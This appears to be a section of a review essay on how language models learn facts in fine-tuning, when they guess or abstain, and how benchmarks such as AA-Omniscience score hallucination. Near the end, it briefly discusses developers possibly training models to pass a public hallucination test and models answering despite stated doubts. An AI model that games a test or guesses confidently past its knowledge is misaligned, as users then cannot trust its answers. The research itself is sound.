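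Interference can at least be reduced. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. To add new facts while forgetting fewer old ones, they used self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training on all the data with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities. The model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on old ones fell by 2 points instead of 15. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation.

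### The answer a model falls back on

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the questions that Kaplan's measure leaves out. When a model has no idea of the answer to a training example, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the resulting answer a "blind guess" and predict that the model will make the same guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

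They tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only the labels of unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while half the unfamiliar questions were labelled B and the other half C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's choices came to an even split between B and C.

One experiment compared three sets of training labels for trivia questions. When all the labels were true answers, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labeled "I don't know", it abstained more instead. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to random examples, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. To teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, the "I don't know" labels therefore have to be on questions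 that this particular model can't answer.

Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options would earn 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, and abstained when they deducted nothing for it.

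The reward model used in preference training is also a language model, and it too guesses when it scores unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained one to score the accuracy of biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5. Many of the true claims in these texts were probably unfamiliar to Llama 2, so the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims highly. They trained another reward model on texts that Llama 2 wrote, where unfamiliar claims are mostly false, and it learned to give such claims low scores. The table gives the share of Llama 2's claims that were true after training with each reward model.

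| Training | Biographies | Plots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2's own texts | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning made about the same number of true claims, so the improvement came from making fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a yellow dog that lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model in the last row described the show only as a series of short films with puppets.

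### Choosing examples to imitate

Both sets of experiments suggest that, before fine-tuning, developers should check which facts in the training examples the model has already learned. They can then drop the facts it hasn't learned, stop training early or relabel the examples.

Relabelling looks the most useful, because it also teaches the model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At its peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 for ordinary fine-tuning. Roughly one in six of the withheld answers would have been right, so abstaining lost fairly few right answers. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the training data, so relabelling seems to have prevented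 most of the damage from longer training.

Keeping only the facts a model knows best would be a mistake, because training on these "highly known" facts gave 40.5% accuracy on the full test, while training on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6%. Most of the difference came from test questions about other "maybe known" facts, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. Training on such facts seems to make a model better at recalling others like them.

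Checking which facts a model knows takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated 170 answers to each question, more than 15 million in all, and a developer has to repeat the work for every new base model. Their method also covers only short answers. A long answer can mix known and unknown facts, so someone would have to check every claim and rewrite the text around the ones the model doesn't know.

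### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model's recall can fail so badly that no amount of ordinary fine-tuning repairs it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing 100,000 people, which let them control every sentence the models saw. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pre-trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

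The models could recite the biographies almost perfectly. What mattered for answering questions was how many versions of each biography they had seen.

| Pre-training text for each person | Accuracy on questions |
| --- | --- |
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

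A model more than five times as large, which went through the single biographies 1,350 times, still scored close to zero.

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's employer from the model's activations partway through the biography. When each person had only one biography, the classifier was right only 2% of the time just after the name, and almost always right just before the employer appeared. The model had in effect learned to associate Meta with Anya Briar Forger's combination of birth date, university and subject rather than with her name, so a question containing only her name lacked the details it needed to recall her employer. With varied biographies, the classifier could predict the employer almost perfectly straight after the name. The pattern also explains most of the 9.7%, because the birth date always followed the name in the single biographies,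 and the models got a third of the birth date questions right.

Adding questions about half the people to the pre-training data also worked. The model then answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, even when each person had only one biography. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy improved for the others too.

These models were trained only on biographies. On the web, well-known facts appear in many wordings, so the problem should mainly affect rare facts, which is where Calderon and colleagues found the weakest recall. Their results also suggest that reasoning before answering could help, because a model can write out what it recalls about Forger until it reaches her employer. This may partly explain why reasoning recovers so many stored facts, although nobody has shown that it would work in these small models.

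### Adding facts by further training

If a model hasn't learned a fact, a developer can continue training it on documents that contain the fact, or have a program look up the documents when a user asks. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* They wrote 910 four-option questions about US events that happened after the models' training data ended. For retrieval, a program searched a collection of Wikipedia passages for those most similar to the question and put them in the prompt.

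| Model | No new information | Trained on the passages | Trained with ten paraphrases | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 50% | 59% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 22% | 39% | 59% |
| Orca 2 7B | 46% | 51% | 57% | 88% |

Retrieval worked much better than training, partly because the questions came from the same passages that the retrieval program searched. Training on the original passages alone did little for two models and made the third worse. Adding paraphrases helped all three, and accuracy kept rising as the number of paraphrases grew from one to ten, as the results with invented biographies suggested it would.

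Ten paraphrases were far too few. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested a method called active reading, in which a model reads an article, proposes ways to study it, such as a timeline or a quiz, and writes new training text in each of those ways. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions, using about 4 billion words of training text for every method they compared. The model answered 7% of the questions correctly before this training, 16% after repeated training on the articles, 26% after paraphrases, 48% after generated questions and 66% after active reading. Without this training, it also scored 66% when the right article was in its prompt.

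Those articles were about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers added 16 times as many, accuracy on the same questions dropped sharply. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pre-training text. The model also made mistakes that look like interference, such as naming Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of a 2010 award that he had won in a different year. A final version, trained on a trillion tokens of rewrites covering all of Wikipedia, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA, up from 7.3%. That is a large gain for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it required training on a scale closer to pre-training than to fine-tuning.

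For small collections of documents, training has caught up with retrieval. An earlier method, EntiGraph, writes new text about how the people, places and things in a document are related. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that EntiGraph raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, about 80% of the gain from retrieval. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined rewritten documents with generated questions and explained answers, and beat retrieval in five of six comparisons.

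| Model and documents | Retrieval | Training | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stories | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical records | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, financial reports | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, stories | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, medical records | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, financial reports | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

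Questions about medical records even helped a model that was learning the stories. They can't have taught it anything about the plots, so they presumably taught it how to recall what it had read. Training still takes a lot of text, especially for small models. Han and colleagues estimate that matching retrieval on the stories takes 102 times as much text as the originals for a 14-billion-parameter model and 813 times as much for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

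It is less clear which way of rewriting is best. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched or beat several elaborate methods by using a few well-designed prompts at large scale. They also found that text generators trained with reinforcement learning lose variety as the amount of text grows. *KItCAT* (2026) gets some of the benefit with fewer resources by corrupting the input text during training, and works best when combined with paraphrases. Nearly all of this work relies on varying the training text.

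Han and colleagues mixed in 10% general web text to limit forgetting, but they left a fuller study of the side effects on old knowledge to later work. Even the best models in the table were wrong on almost a fifth of the questions about documents they had been trained on at length, so models still need good confidence estimates after gaining new knowledge.

### Giving the model a source

Without a source, a model has to judge whether it has stored the answer and can recall it. Retrieval changes this judgment, because the chance of being right then depends mostly on whether the passages contain the answer and whether the model reads them correctly.

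Suppose a search finds the answer for 80% of questions, the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, and it can answer 10% of the remaining questions from memory. It will be right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 78% of the time. Stating 78% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated but of little use. A model that can tell whether the retrieved passages answer the question would state 95% when they do and 10% when they don't.

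Retrieved passages can fail in several ways. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that splitting documents into pieces scatters the evidence, that the top search results may not cover it, and that models can misread long prompts. According to *FineTuneBench* (2024), models also don't reliably follow a passage that conflicts with what they learned in pre-training. Bad passages can also make answers less accurate. On one of Ovadia and colleagues' chemistry tests, Llama 2 scored 37% without retrieval, 28% with one passage and 38% with five. The test was small, but across all their tests they found no number of passages that reliably worked best. Even with the correct Wikipedia articles in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 missed 9% of the SimpleQA questions that Lin and colleagues used.

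This judgment should be easier to train than judgments about memory, because a developer can easily remove the relevant passage from a prompt but can't look inside a model to see which facts it lacks. RLCR's training questions were made this way, and the model learned to state well-calibrated confidence on similar questions. TruthRL's reward for abstaining also cut errors when the model had documents to read. The model may still remember the answer without the passage, so the reward has to depend on whether the answer is right, not just on whether the passage was there.

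### Recognising the gap

If a model never learned a fact and has no source to consult, no reward can make it produce that fact except by luck. Training can still teach it to recognize that it doesn't know. This training can draw on features like those Gemma 2 has for unfamiliar names, though they help less when the name is familiar and only the fact is missing.

When a model recognises that it never learned a fact, it still needs to estimate how likely its guess is to be right, which is harder. The right confidence is about 1 in 365 for a birthday the model doesn't know, but it could be well above half for the winner of an election. Mistral 7B correctly answered 48% of questions about events after its training data ended, compared with 25% expected by chance. Ovadia and colleagues attribute this partly to reasoning from older knowledge.

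The timing of that judgment also matters. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only by reasoning, so a model that declined whenever it couldn't answer immediately would miss those facts. But reasoning rarely recovers a fact that the model hasn't stored, so uncertainty after reasoning is a better sign than uncertainty before it that the model should search or abstain.

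## What the models in use show

Most of the training experiments so far used small open models. Commercial models are much larger, and their developers publish little about their training, so outsiders mostly have to judge that training by testing the finished models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests whether models admit when they don't know an answer.

### A test that penalises guessing

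Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write questions from official documentation and other recognised sources, then revise or remove the ambiguous ones. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

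The models can't search for answers. The prompt asks for just the answer and adds that saying "I don't know" is better than being wrong. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Besides accuracy, the test reports two measures:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct).

The net score uses the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues with a penalty of 1 point per error, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. But the prompt doesn't state the penalty.

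When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, reports a rate of 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Larger open models got more answers right, but they weren't consistently better at abstaining instead of answering wrongly. That fits the view that whether a model abstains depends heavily on post-training, though these models differ in many ways besides size.

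### The same answers under different measures

In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads this version with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

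Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which is 12% for Fable 5.2. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be between 51% and 63%.

The table compares it with three models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some of the numbers are calculated from the published ones in the same way. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers.

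| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate in the table, yet its answers are less likely to be wrong than those of Opus 5.5. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so it leaves out every correct answer. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the nine questions it got neither right nor wrong, it would have 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, even though it made no more errors than before.

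Small models can do very well on this measure because refusing to answer takes no knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has a hallucination rate of 8%, one of the lowest on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original test in September 2026, at 1%. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

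Accuracy has the opposite fault, because it rewards guessing. The net score balances the two, but it uses a fixed penalty for errors, and a different penalty can change the ranking. Fable 5.2 would beat the two Gemini models as long as the penalty was less than about 3 points. With a penalty of 9, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, Fable 5.2 would score −29 and Argon would score 30, though the models might answer more cautiously if the prompt stated that penalty. On these figures, Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who can easily check its answers, and Argon for someone who can't.

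### What changed between successive models

Comparing models from the same developer gives some idea of whether abstention is improving. The table uses the original version of the test.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 39 | 5 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15% |
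| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |

The clearest change is from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only one fewer right answer. If the newer model could have answered the same questions correctly as the older one, only about 1 in 18 of the additional answers it withheld would have been right. It could hardly have withheld so few right answers among them without a usable signal of which answers were likely to be right. The comparison uses the older model's hallucination rate of 88% from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), its accuracy from the March 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the newer model's net score of 33 from the April edition.

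Argon gave about 14 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also 5 fewer right ones. If the two models know the same facts, about a quarter of the answers Argon withheld would have been right. The true share may be higher, because Argon is a much stronger model in general and probably knows more. TruthRL reports a similar pattern, where each further drop in errors came with the loss of more right answers as the reward for abstaining increased.

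OpenAI's models improved in a different way, by knowing more as well as guessing less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 51% and an accuracy of 63%. It made about 30 fewer errors per 100 questions than GPT-5, partly because it answered far more of them correctly. Even with GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81%, it would have made only 30 errors, compared with GPT-5's 49. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for between 12 and 19 of the 30 avoided errors, depending on which change one counts first, and less guessing accounts for the rest.

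The rate can be misleading. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 73% for Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 made fewer errors. Fable 5.1 seems to have correctly answered most of the questions that it attempted and Claude 4.1 Opus declined.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

These comparisons show that developers can cut wrong answers sharply from one model to the next, but not how they did it. The name Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests a revision of Gemini 3 Pro, but the drop in wrong answers could come from a reward for abstaining, better examples in supervised fine-tuning, or a different base model. Outsiders don't know how large these models are. Artificial Analysis suggested that Gemini 3 Pro might be much larger than its competitors, but inferred this only from its high accuracy.

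Developers could also have trained for this kind of test, since its scoring rule and a tenth of its questions had been public since November 2025. They could do this without cheating, by training a model to decline short factual questions when the prompt invites it to. Such a model might still invent facts in a long answer or a casual conversation. Moon's experiments give a reason to worry about this, because one added line about abstaining changed small models' behaviour far more than the stated threshold did.

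More reasoning can also make a model hallucinate more. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% with medium reasoning and 11% with high reasoning. If it gets about half the questions right at the medium setting, the extra reasoning raises its wrong answers from about 2 to about 5 per 100 questions. Longer reasoning presumably turns some abstentions into right answers and others into wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't seem to give more wrong answers when it reasons longer. Between its high and maximum settings, its accuracy rises from 77% to 79%, while its share of wrong answers stays at 12% or 13%.

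Changing the test can change the rate as much as changing the model does. Argon's rate fell from 15% on the original test to 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions could explain this pattern, since even a model that answers only when it is sure loses points if the reference answer is wrong. But the company also changed the mix of questions, so faulty questions are only one possible cause. Because the two versions differ, Fable 5.1's 73% on the old one and Fable 5.2's 57% on the new one don't establish that Anthropic's models now guess less.

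### What developers gain by training for it

Kalai and colleagues doubted that a separate hallucination test would change much while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Artificial Analysis has gone part of the way towards their remedy by including abstention in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the total weight and the "non-hallucination" rate 5%. A model therefore earns

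10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

out of 15 points. Refusing every question earns 5 points, the same as getting 30% right with a hallucination rate of 60%. Fable 5.2 and Carbon both earn about 10 points, although Fable 5.2 gets 21 more questions right per 100.

At high accuracy, this formula can lower a model's score for giving more right answers. If Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention with a right answer, the gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, which would subtract 0.14 points. Using the net score would avoid this, because a right answer always raises it.

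Elsewhere in the index, models rarely get credit for declining. The coding and research tests mostly give credit for completed work. In AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted test of office work, models can call a tool to abandon a task, but the prompt includes an instruction not to use it "to escape difficulty". That instruction is sensible for measuring ability, but a developer who wants a high place in the index has much more to gain from attempts than from well-judged refusals.

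### Answering from documents and with search

AA-Omniscience tests memory alone, but many commercial systems can look things up. Abstaining is worth more in those systems because it can trigger a search. If a system searched whenever the model gave neither a right nor a wrong answer, and 80% of searches led to a right answer, the figures above imply that Fable 5.2 would get about 86 right answers per 100 and Argon about 88. If 95% of searches succeeded, the totals would be about 88 and 95. In both cases, Argon would search more than five times as often as Fable 5.2, which takes time and money.

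Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with outside tools. Haiku got 16% of the original questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. But knowledge also helps a model search. A model that takes MCP to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing when the user means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

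Models' work still needs to be checked for invented facts when they have the source documents. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, a model reads case documents and writes memos, summaries and other legal work for 120 private tasks. Harvey found that hallucinations were a main reason experts preferred one otherwise thorough response over another. Artificial Analysis therefore added a check in version 1.1. One model flags claims that contradict the documents, cite something that isn't in them or have no basis in the record. Another model re-examines each flagged claim and drops the flag if it can't confirm the problem. The check doesn't cover citations to statutes or case law, so it would miss an invented court decision.

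A single serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. On the main measure, so does missing any point on the checklist, which typically has 55. A memo that lacks a required fact would therefore score zero anyway, so the penalty for hallucinations doesn't discourage filling the gap with a guess. The test also reports a more lenient measure that allows one or two missed points but no serious hallucinations, so leaving out a doubtful claim can be better for the score than including it.

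### Abstention scores and calibration

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still be well calibrated. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might be certain of 61 answers out of 100, 60% sure of another 30, and have no idea about the remaining 9. If it answers only when it is more than 50% sure, which is the best policy under the net score, it gets 61 + 18 = 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. These are exactly Fable 5.2's results. But a badly overconfident model that was completely certain of all 91 answers and wrong about 12 of them would get the same scores, so the published figures can't distinguish the two.

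Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5's stated confidence on SimpleQA was much more accurate than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4. Yet when GPT-5 didn't get a question right on AA-Omniscience, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time rather than declining to answer, compared with 64% for Grok 4. The questions and prompts were different, but the results suggest that GPT-5 could report its doubts when asked and often answered despite them.

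The grading also doesn't record partial confidence. In one of the grader's examples, a model asked who proposed a thought experiment replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the grader marks the reply as not attempted. In another example, the grader marks "1.5" as incorrect because the reference answer is "1.5.0", although few users would call that a hallucination.

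Choosing hard questions can also make models look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. If the test's developers remove half of the questions it got right because they are too easy, the model is right on 40 of the remaining 60, or 67%. Its confidence is still 80%, which now looks 13 points too high. AA-Omniscience selects for difficulty, so its error rates aren't estimates of how often users would see errors on ordinary questions.

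A test can measure calibration only if it records how sure a model is of each answer. HLE-Diamond, another test in the Intelligence Index, asks for a confidence score with every answer to its 1,000 expert questions, but Artificial Analysis reports only accuracy. On the original version of the exam, most of the first models tested had calibration errors above 70%. Publishing calibration error and AUROC for current models would show whether they have become better at recognising their own errors or have just learned to state lower confidence on hard questions.
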